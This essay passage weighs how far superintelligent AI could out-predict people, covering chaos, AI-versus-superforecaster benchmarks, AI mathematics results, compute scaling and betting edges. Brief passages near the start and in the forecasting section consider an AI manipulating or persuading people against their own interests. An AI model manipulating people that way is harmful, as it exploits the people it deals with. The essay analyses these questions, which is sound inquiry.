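The brain is Heninger and Johnson's most controversial example. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the Lyapunov time of this chaos at typically under a second. Heninger and Johnson infer that even a superintelligence might find people hard to predict, and therefore hard to manipulate. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could use one sentence to set off a long, exactly planned chain of events. It is much weaker against ordinary persuasion,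 because a salesperson can know that a discount usually works without knowing which neurons will fire.

AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. As evidence, they cite higher cognitive test scores among Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists than among mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a human executive with AI advisers might be able to compete with a superintelligent AI executive. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, since people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. The Swedish scores could also mean that such leaders need charisma more than extra intelligence. AI Impacts does expect each further gain in intelligence to help less where chaos matters, which would also affect how quickly an AI could surpass people.

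A common objection to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out things people have already done in the same chaotic world, such as flying to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable, and recent progress in weather forecasting suggests they haven't. I think Heninger and Johnson are right that some predictions are impossible for anyone, but we can't infer much from this about how many useful ones remain undiscovered.

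### Better data, steering and robust plans

One option for a capable agent that can't predict a system is to collect better data. Heninger and Johnson point out that this has only logarithmic returns in a chaotic system with steady error growth. Under the real butterfly effect, it eventually gains almost nothing. More data helps most when someone could have recorded the decisive fact but didn't, as with the bail records that omitted whether a defendant could get to court.

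The agent can also steer the system as it runs. Suppose a camera measures the pinball's position to within 0.1 mm, and a magnet can push the ball slightly between bounces. By the next disk, the error has grown to somewhat over half a millimetre. The controller then measures again and corrects the path before the error grows further. It could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely with a camera a million times less precise than the atom-sized measurement that allowed 12 bounces. Sensitive dependence helps the controller, because small pushes have large effects.

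Steering a chaotic system, however, requires constant access to it. AI Impacts explains that the controller's pushes must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must come faster than the Lyapunov time. A camera and a magnet can control one pinball this way. To control the weather, an agent would need to measure disturbances across the whole atmosphere, work out what each push would do, and keep adjusting day after day. People can already seed clouds, but they are far from being able to steer a hurricane. If the controller loses contact, the system soon becomes unpredictable again. Other people may also work against the controller.

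The remaining option is a plan that works whatever happens. The pinball player's ramp is one example, and a reservoir is another, for a farmer who can't predict next summer's rain. Intelligence helps invent such plans even when it doesn't improve the forecast. They work best when the range of possible outcomes is known and preparing for all of them is affordable. A coastal city can build a sea wall without knowing the date of the next storm, but it still needs a forecast to decide when to evacuate, because it can't evacuate every week.

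## AI and human forecasters of world events

Nobody knows how much of the error in forecasts of elections, wars and interest rates is irreducible. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think people are already close to the limit of how accurate such forecasts can be.

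They argue that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that superhuman speed matters in few other tasks. They have in mind strong human opponents, particularly teams with simple automated tools, and are unsure how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and a simple correction can often fix poor calibration.

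### Tetlock's experts

People have misjudged this limit before. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In a 2005 book, he reported that the average expert was barely more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming the latest trend would continue.

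The experts forecast poorly mostly because of their own limits, not because world politics was close to unpredictable. In a tournament that a US intelligence agency started in 2011, Tetlock's team found volunteers who forecast much better than the rest year after year, and called the top 2% superforecasters.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Another 250 are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

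In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41; two from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it, and a p-value of 0.14 is weaker support than 0.41.

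AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above them by July. These questions suit software because answering them mostly involves looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. Cassi's system was also the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

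The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different questions since then, so comparing them relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute warns that this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. In Tetlock's earlier research, teams consistently did better than individuals. The objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

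Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system did only as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, and the Fed did cut rates. But the market already put the chance above 90%, so this one success is very weak evidence that superforecasters are better than the market. *Not So Fast* says that they have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much stronger evidence.

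The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from it seem to have appeared by early December.

### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that avoid some of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the bots in the same season. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. Metaculus chooses the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on separate questions, so a bot can't be selected because of lucky answers to the questions used to compare the teams.

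For an event that happens, the bot team's score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The averages are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column below converts them into probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome if the professionals give it 60% |
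|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

Bots closed nearly the whole gap with human forecasters in about a year. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the implied standard error is about 3 points, so either side could really be ahead by up to 6 points. The change between spring and summer was not significant either.

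Some individual professionals still did better than any bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in a combined ranking, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

Extra computation helped when it went into each bot's reasoning, but adding more bots to a team did harm after a point. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt at ordinary and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at higher effort. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 scored by a team of the best ten, presumably because the weaker bots pulled the combined forecast away from the better bots' forecasts.

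Metaculus also holds a cup in which humans and bots compete as individuals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks they are close, though he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches.

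His explanation of the bots' progress goes against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters. People often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another.

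*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI as equal to or better than top humans on traditional forecasting questions by November. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems had done significantly worse on those about a year earlier.

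Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with trained humans, which they didn't rule out, but there is no good evidence that it is meaningfully better. Many of the questions are about business, science or technology, so the totals could hide a small difference in either direction on geopolitics.

### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, a system can look skilled by repeating other people's forecasts. Each question includes the price from its source platform, so a system given a price of 36% can answer 36%. The institute reported that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

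In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by only copying the market's price. ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so lower scores are better. If the market price is 36%, a system forecasts 30% and the event doesn't happen, the market's error is 0.1296 and the system's is 0.09, which gives the system a score of −0.0396. A forecaster who submits the market's own price scores 0.

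Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system (−0.0220) and the superforecasters (−0.0173) came closest. Both would pass a significance test without that correction, and others had singled them out before this analysis, so luck is a less likely explanation. The difference between their scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

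The count of 442 slightly exaggerates how badly the entries did. Dominus says they were compared with the price that forecasters were shown, but ForecastBench uses the price from ten days later, when the forecasts were due. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier price. A fairer comparison uses the published index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the earlier price would score 70.93, and 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than that.

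Copying the price beats about three quarters of the systems. Without the price, the institute's own test models scored 51.5, hardly better than always saying 50%. With it they scored 68.1, but their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself. Copying does better because the models' own reasoning moved their forecasts away from the price and made them worse. This is a less-is-more effect, and the remedy is a compromise like the baker's halfway forecast.

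The superforecasters saw the price too, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed about right. A market question therefore measures how much a forecaster adds to the crowd's opinion. Forecasters can't add much on most questions, since half have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Another weakness of the leaderboard is that a forecaster's index can change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters made none between April and August, and their adjusted score on market questions stayed at −0.0173, but their index on those questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the market had done worse on the newer questions that set the scale. The adjusted score also rests on only 57 resolved market questions, which count for as much in their overall score as 521 dataset questions.

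### Small gains over simple models

Markets may be hard to beat because they are near the limit of what anyone can predict. Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist who helped run a large comparison of markets with simpler methods, thinks this is roughly right.

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, studied more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. For football, their main simple model used only the advantage of playing at home and each team's record over its last 16 games:

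chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

If the home team has won 10 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 6 of theirs, this gives 0.58 + 0.125, or about 70%. The researchers also used each method to predict the difference in points. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

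| Method | RMSE in points |
|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 |
| Home advantage and win records | 13.7 |
| Average forecast of contest entrants | 13.4 |
| Las Vegas betting market | 13.3 |

The football betting market, where people had bet more than a billion dollars in one year, was only 3% more accurate than a model with three numbers in it. For films, the market beat a model based on the number of screens and Google searches by about 6%.

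According to Goel and colleagues, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien had earlier corrected opinion polls for overstating the leader's chances and got better predictions than an election market. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) then studied betting on US presidential elections before scientific polling began. Those markets predicted elections almost as well as polls did later, and much better than markets did once polls existed. So bettors could find useful information without polls, but markets had much less to add when public polls already contained most of that information.

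In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans at forecasting in the next couple of years, and makes no claim about a true superintelligence.

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but not about what it implies. They think people are close to the limit in many areas and chess is an exception. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception and AI will become far better than people at most other things. He compares their argument to saying that superintelligence won't matter because AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

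Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and Reeves does accept this half of their prediction as a fair test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise existing tests for asking too little of the people being persuaded. Some only asked whether participants believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. A convincing test would have to involve persuading people to accept a serious loss, which would usually be unethical. Forecasting results are unlikely to show whether the prediction about persuasion is right, because chance doesn't limit a persuader in the same way as a forecaster. A persuader's success depends on how far people resist, and that may vary with how long the persuader keeps trying and how much it knows about them.

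### How much room is left

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. In his post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he replies to Reeves that 3% sounds small only because so much of a football score is chance. Knowing the two teams' records lowered the error by 0.8 points, and the market lowered it by another 0.4, half as much.

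Alexander also argues that sport is a bad guide to other events because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage over the simple model was still small, with an RMSE of 13.2 against 13.5. But those games were also between professional teams under the same salary cap.

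A better comparison is how much forecasters improve on always saying 50%. Football markets lower the Brier score by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals lower it by 0.13 on their questions. Part of that difference comes from base rates. About 70% of Metaculus questions resolve as no, so always saying 30% would improve the score by 0.04. In football, always giving the home team a 58% chance improves it by less than 0.01. Subtracting these gains leaves improvements of about 0.09 for Metaculus's professionals and 0.03 for football markets, so Alexander is right that world events are more predictable than football games.

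This still doesn't show how much forecasts could improve. The professionals' Brier score is about 0.12, and chance could account for all of that or hardly any of it. There is some evidence of avoidable error in particular fields. Alexander wrote in a November post that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year, a bias that better reasoning could reduce. De Neufville points out that bots still can't read some web pages that people can, so they could probably score better than they do now.

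### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander estimates the limit using a forecasting scale based on Metaculus results. Always saying 50% scores −20, the best AI systems score about 30, professional forecasters 35 and perfect forecasts 100. He then makes three estimates, which he calls anchors, of the best possible AI's score. Each takes an improvement from elsewhere and assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much.

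Alexander illustrates the results with an event that happens after a market put its probability at 50%. The best possible AI would on average have given that event 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the anchor. Even the lowest of these averages can come from forecasts that differ much more from the market's. Suppose the market probability is 50% on each of 100 questions, and a well-calibrated AI gives 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest. Then 32 events happen in the first group and 18 in the second, and the AI's average probability for those 50 events is 54%.

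| Improvement taken as the model | Limit on the scale | Average probability for an event that happens | Forecasts that would produce it | Lead over the market in Metaculus's head-to-head points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a betting market | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 4 |
| From professionals to the best human team | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 6 |
| From the best chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 12 |

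The first anchor is based on the assumption that AI will improve on human forecasts by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study. The arithmetic is reasonable, since lowering the RMSE by 3–6% lowers the squared error by about 6–12%, and forecasts of 64% and 36% lower it by 8% compared with always forecasting 50%. But the markets in that study had information that the simple models lacked, such as injuries. AI might add less than that if it reads the same news as human forecasters, or more if it reads sources they don't have time for.

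The second anchor depends on Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters. Alexander gives them a score of 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adds that gap again to get 65. The 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which he describes as something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers suggested 40 for more realistic conditions, which would cut the gap to 5 points and the anchor to 45. The score also has a selection problem like the optimizer's curse, since the team with the best record has probably been lucky as well as good.

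For the third anchor, Alexander estimates that the best chess players are about three pawns short of perfect play, because programs can now beat them after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals to Samotsvety's score. The resulting limit is even more sensitive to that score, rising from 55 to 95 when the score rises from 40 to 50.

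Chess is also a doubtful comparison because the board shows both players everything they need. Some of Alexander's early readers objected that AI could practise chess against itself millions of times. He answered that this affects how hard it is to build a good forecaster, not how far people are from the limit. This is fair, but it doesn't address missing information and chance, which limit forecasters but not chess players. The estimated room for improvement also depends on which game is the model, and would have been zero for noughts and crosses.

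None of the anchors measures irreducible error. Each adds a positive amount to the best human score, so the method could not have shown that humans were already at the limit. Alexander acknowledges that the numbers are rough and that he guessed some of them with the help of AI. The anchors are mainly useful for showing what a given amount of improvement would look like.

### What would decide the question

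Reeves expects AI to end up slightly ahead of the best humans, while Alexander's anchors imply a lead of 4 to 12 points on questions where the human forecast is 50%. The two views could be hard to distinguish at the low end of that range. If AI forecasts were 64% or 36%, an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual significance level would require about 370 such questions. If they were 74% or 26%, about 115 would be enough. In spring the professionals answered only 99 questions that counted, and many of their forecasts were probably far from 50%.

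A good test would therefore pool several seasons of geopolitical questions. Human teams would answer them at the same time as the AI systems and could discuss and update their forecasts, but nobody would see a market price. The organisers should also correct the humans' calibration before comparing scores, since Narayanan and Kapoor didn't want the result to depend on a fault that simple software can fix.

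An AI lead of around 10 points over the human teams, sustained over several hundred questions, would refute both their prediction and Reeves's. If AI stayed within about 2 points of the teams while new models kept improving at other tasks, both predictions would look right about forecasting. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggested that we would have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

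Even a long plateau in accuracy wouldn't prove that the remaining error was chance, just as it didn't in the Fragile Families Challenge. The AI systems and human forecasters might lack the same facts. Researchers could check this by giving some of the AI systems private data, such as shipping records or unpublished polls.

Human forecasters may also stop being an independent comparison. De Neufville says the best ones already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. If they start to adopt its probabilities too, humans and AI will score about the same however good AI gets. The organisers would therefore need to record what help the human teams had from AI.

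## Problems where extra computation keeps paying

Quick, reliable checking helps explain why extra computation has kept improving results in mathematics and board games. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, often the same day. A forecaster may wait months to learn what happened, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the forecast.

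These fields lack most of the obstacles described so far. A program can check the answers, so a long search needn't settle on a wrong answer that looks good. The rules stay fixed, so a pattern learned from old chess games still holds in new ones. The baker has to wait a week for each new Saturday, but a chess program can play thousands of games against itself overnight, so here computation supplies the data that reduce variance. No facts are missing, because the position determines the best move just as 8,633 determines its prime factors.

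Few practical problems have all these advantages. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, and the laws of physics don't change, but nobody can rerun the atmosphere to get more data. Programmers can test code automatically, but the tests may miss mistakes. Whether AI researchers can easily check their ideas matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion.

### More attempts with a reliable checker

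Suppose an AI has a small chance p of finding a correct proof each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, then after n of them

chance of at least one correct proof = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

If an AI has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt, a checker lets it keep trying until a proof passes. Without a checker, it could write 100 proofs and about one would be correct, but if it picked one at random, its chance of being right would still be 1%.

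Real attempts aren't fully independent, because the same model tends to miss the same ideas. If an AI has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest, it will solve about 50% of the set with 1,000 attempts at each problem, and a million more attempts will add almost nothing.

Harder problems also require a more reliable checker. Suppose the checker accepts one bad proof in 1,000. When 1% of attempts are correct, 91% of the accepted proofs are correct. When only 0.01% are correct, the figure falls to 9%, so most of the accepted proofs that a longer search finds are wrong.

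### The 2026 results in mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

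The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem on which it made progress. If every problem had the same 9% chance of progress, seven attempts at each would produce progress on about half of them. The true share is probably lower, because the problems left after the first attempt are harder on average.

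About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

One of the October papers brought mathematicians closer to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture places certain zeros of the zeta function on the centre line of a vertical strip. Previously, mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from the outer eighth on each side, though this took more than the standard procedure.

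Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so human expertise replaced some of the extra attempts that would otherwise have been needed. Written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead.

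Nobody could read a proof of that length, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day after four checks:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
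- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers confirmed this, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the checks finished without errors. Checks of a 76,000-line version, posted five days after the first, also succeeded. Only the meaning of the statement needed human judgment, which is about as close as any field gets to a perfect checker.

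*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which is only a rough measure of importance. Counterexamples that disprove a general claim are the easiest results to check, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

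Easy checking speeds up proving much more than understanding. Rubinstein's guide to the new proof, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long two days after the announcement, but the central inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the guide itself doesn't prove. The practical benefits may take longer still. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026, in *The Mathocalypse*) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results but had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

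### Playing strength and computation

Board games allow more exact measurements, because researchers can vary the computation and play the resulting programs against each other. The Elo system rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts their results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half, so a player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%.

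Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs used AlphaZero, a method that improves a neural network by having it play against itself while searching through possible moves. Strength rose smoothly, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until the programs played perfectly. Before that point, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games.

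Jones points out that a simple contest gives the same figure. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. Computation in Hex may work similarly, by letting a program choose from a larger pool of strategies, but Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

Programs could also make up for less training by searching more during the game. Ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same steady relationship between strength and the logarithm of computation in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

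Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Training on a 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much computation. Beating every human at a large game takes far less computation than that.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked at decades of programs in several fields and found that steady gains had required exponential growth in computation.

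| Field | Change associated with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo points |
| Go | +246 Elo points |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | +6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 |

The protein figure comes from only five systems. In chess, each tenfold increase in computation adds 242 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 80% against the previous program. The returns are constant by that measure, but they fall steeply per unit of computation, because the second tenfold increase takes ten times as much computation as the first and adds the same number of points.

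Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power. That figure is probably too high, because programmers were also improving their methods as computers got faster. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at the world champion's level on a desktop computer from 1994. Still, the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had separately estimated that a tenfold increase in speed added about 200 rating points, so computation itself seems to have a large effect.

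The average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The error can't keep falling by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computation, because nine more increases would bring it to zero, which imperfect measurements and chaos make impossible.

### A small edge, repeated many times

A gain in accuracy that barely changes a forecasting score can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of an event at 50%, so that a one-dollar bet either wins or loses a dollar. A forecaster who knows that the true chance is 54% has an expected Brier score of 0.2484, only slightly better than the market's 0.25.

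For even-odds bets like this, the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run is a share 2p − 1 of one's wealth. This rule is known as the Kelly criterion, after the physicist John L. Kelly Jr. Here it gives 8%. A win multiplies the forecaster's money by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.92, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92) = 0.0032

That is 0.32% per bet. Over 1,000 independent bets, the typical result is e^3.2, or about 25 times the starting money.

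| True chance when the price is 50% | Best stake | Growth per bet | Typical result of 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | 1.2 times |
| 52% | 4% | 0.08% | 2.2 times |
| 54% | 8% | 0.32% | 25 times |
| 56% | 12% | 0.72% | about 1,360 times |

Doubling the edge roughly quadruples the growth rate. But even after 1,000 bets, the forecaster with a 54% chance of winning each bet has about an 11% risk of ending with less money than they started with.

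Markets rarely allow anything like this because large bets move the price. If the forecaster's own purchases raise the average price from 50 to 52 cents per dollar of winnings, the typical result falls from 25 times to 2.2 times, even with the best stake for the new price. The stakes grow with the forecaster's wealth, so this problem gets worse as the forecaster wins.

Bets are also often correlated. Suppose the 1,000 bets are on 100 elections, with ten bets on each that win or lose together. Staking 8% on every bet would put 80% of the money on one election and soon lead to ruin. Splitting the 8% among the ten bets avoids this, but it leaves only 100 independent bets, so the money typically grows by 38%. A forecaster who finds only 50 good opportunities gains about 17%.

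Bettors also have to estimate the 54% chance themselves. If the market is right and they are wrong, someone who stakes 8% of their money each time will typically lose 96% of it over 1,000 bets. It would take about 1,200 bets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 54% success rate from luck. Bettors who choose the events where their estimates differ most from the price will also tend to overestimate their edge, because of the optimizer's curse.

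### Contests and chains of steps

In a contest, the payoff depends on who is ahead, not on how far ahead they are. Suppose two players play a game in which the first to blunder loses. One makes a sound move 99% of the time and the other 98%. The stronger player wins about two thirds of the games, because the weaker one blunders twice as often, and wins 94% of 21-game matches.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess program Komodo's 2016 Elo rating with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. Based on those ratings, Komodo should score about 94% per game against Carlsen. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

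Long tasks can magnify small differences in accuracy even without an opponent. If a project has 20 steps and every one has to succeed, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of projects. At 99% per step, the worker completes 82%.

But the gains from winning a contest come at someone else's expense. If both players buy the same chess program, both play much better but neither gets an advantage. A trading firm can therefore make a fortune from slightly better forecasts while the economy gains very little. By contrast, making a chain of steps more reliable doesn't require anyone to lose.

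### Flat maxima

Large differences in a decision sometimes barely change the result. Suppose a loaf costs a baker $1 to make and the number sold on a Saturday is 250 − 50 × price. The best price is $3, at which the baker sells 100 loaves and earns $200. At $2.70 or $3.30, the profit is $195.50. A 10% error in the price therefore reduces profit by only about 2%.

This is called a flat maximum. Near the top of a smooth curve the slope is close to zero, so the loss grows with the square of the error. Halving the baker's error would save another $3.38 a Saturday, but profit varies by chance by $20 or so from week to week, so there would be little reason to pay a brilliant analyst to find the exact price. Equal weights on correlated cues work well for the same reason. The size of the forecaster's bets also has a flat maximum, since staking 6% instead of 8% keeps 94% of the growth rate.

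The value of a 2% improvement depends on what is being improved. A shipping company that spends $97 for every $100 of revenue can raise its profit by almost a third by cutting costs by 1%. Branwen cites shipping as a business where the last few percent of efficiency could give a company a major advantage over its rivals. A flat maximum also describes only one kind of decision, and an analyst who can't improve the price of bread might still notice that the shop should sell sandwiches.

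### Does computational complexity limit AI?

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If the computation grows with the square of the size, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can solve a problem about 32 times larger in the same time. If the computation doubles with each added element, the faster computer can handle only about ten more elements. Many important problems seem to be of this second kind, at least when the answer must be exact even in the worst case.

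The writer Ramez Naam used such facts to argue against a sudden leap in AI power. He pointed out that computational chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet their problems are still hard. Nathan Myhrvold similarly argued that people who work on computationally hard problems, such as those in mathematics, would not run out of work. Branwen reconstructs the argument as a series of steps. Most tasks that matter are hard in this technical sense, so even the best AI can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Its rewards are therefore only slightly greater, which has only small consequences in the long run. Branwen considers each step questionable or false.

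The evidence against the first step is strong. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet programs have solved cases with 85,900 cities exactly. For 1,904,711 places around the world, they found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Most real cases are easier than the worst one, and an almost perfect answer is usually good enough. Chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, yet computers have long been better at them than people, and the 2026 results show that mathematics is not an exception.

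Approximation doesn't always help. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases, and a nearly correct key won't decrypt a message. Branwen answers that an attacker can change the problem. Intelligence agencies have read encrypted messages by tampering with computers in the post or stealing keys, without solving the mathematical problem. This is a good reply about espionage, but these methods depend on access and resources as well as intelligence.

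Branwen also argues that better code and specialised hardware can bring speedups of several orders of magnitude, letting an AI handle problems several times larger than its rivals can. This is right when computing time grows with the square or cube of the problem's size. But when computing time doubles with each added element, a millionfold speedup adds only about 20 elements, which supports the critics unless a faster method exists.

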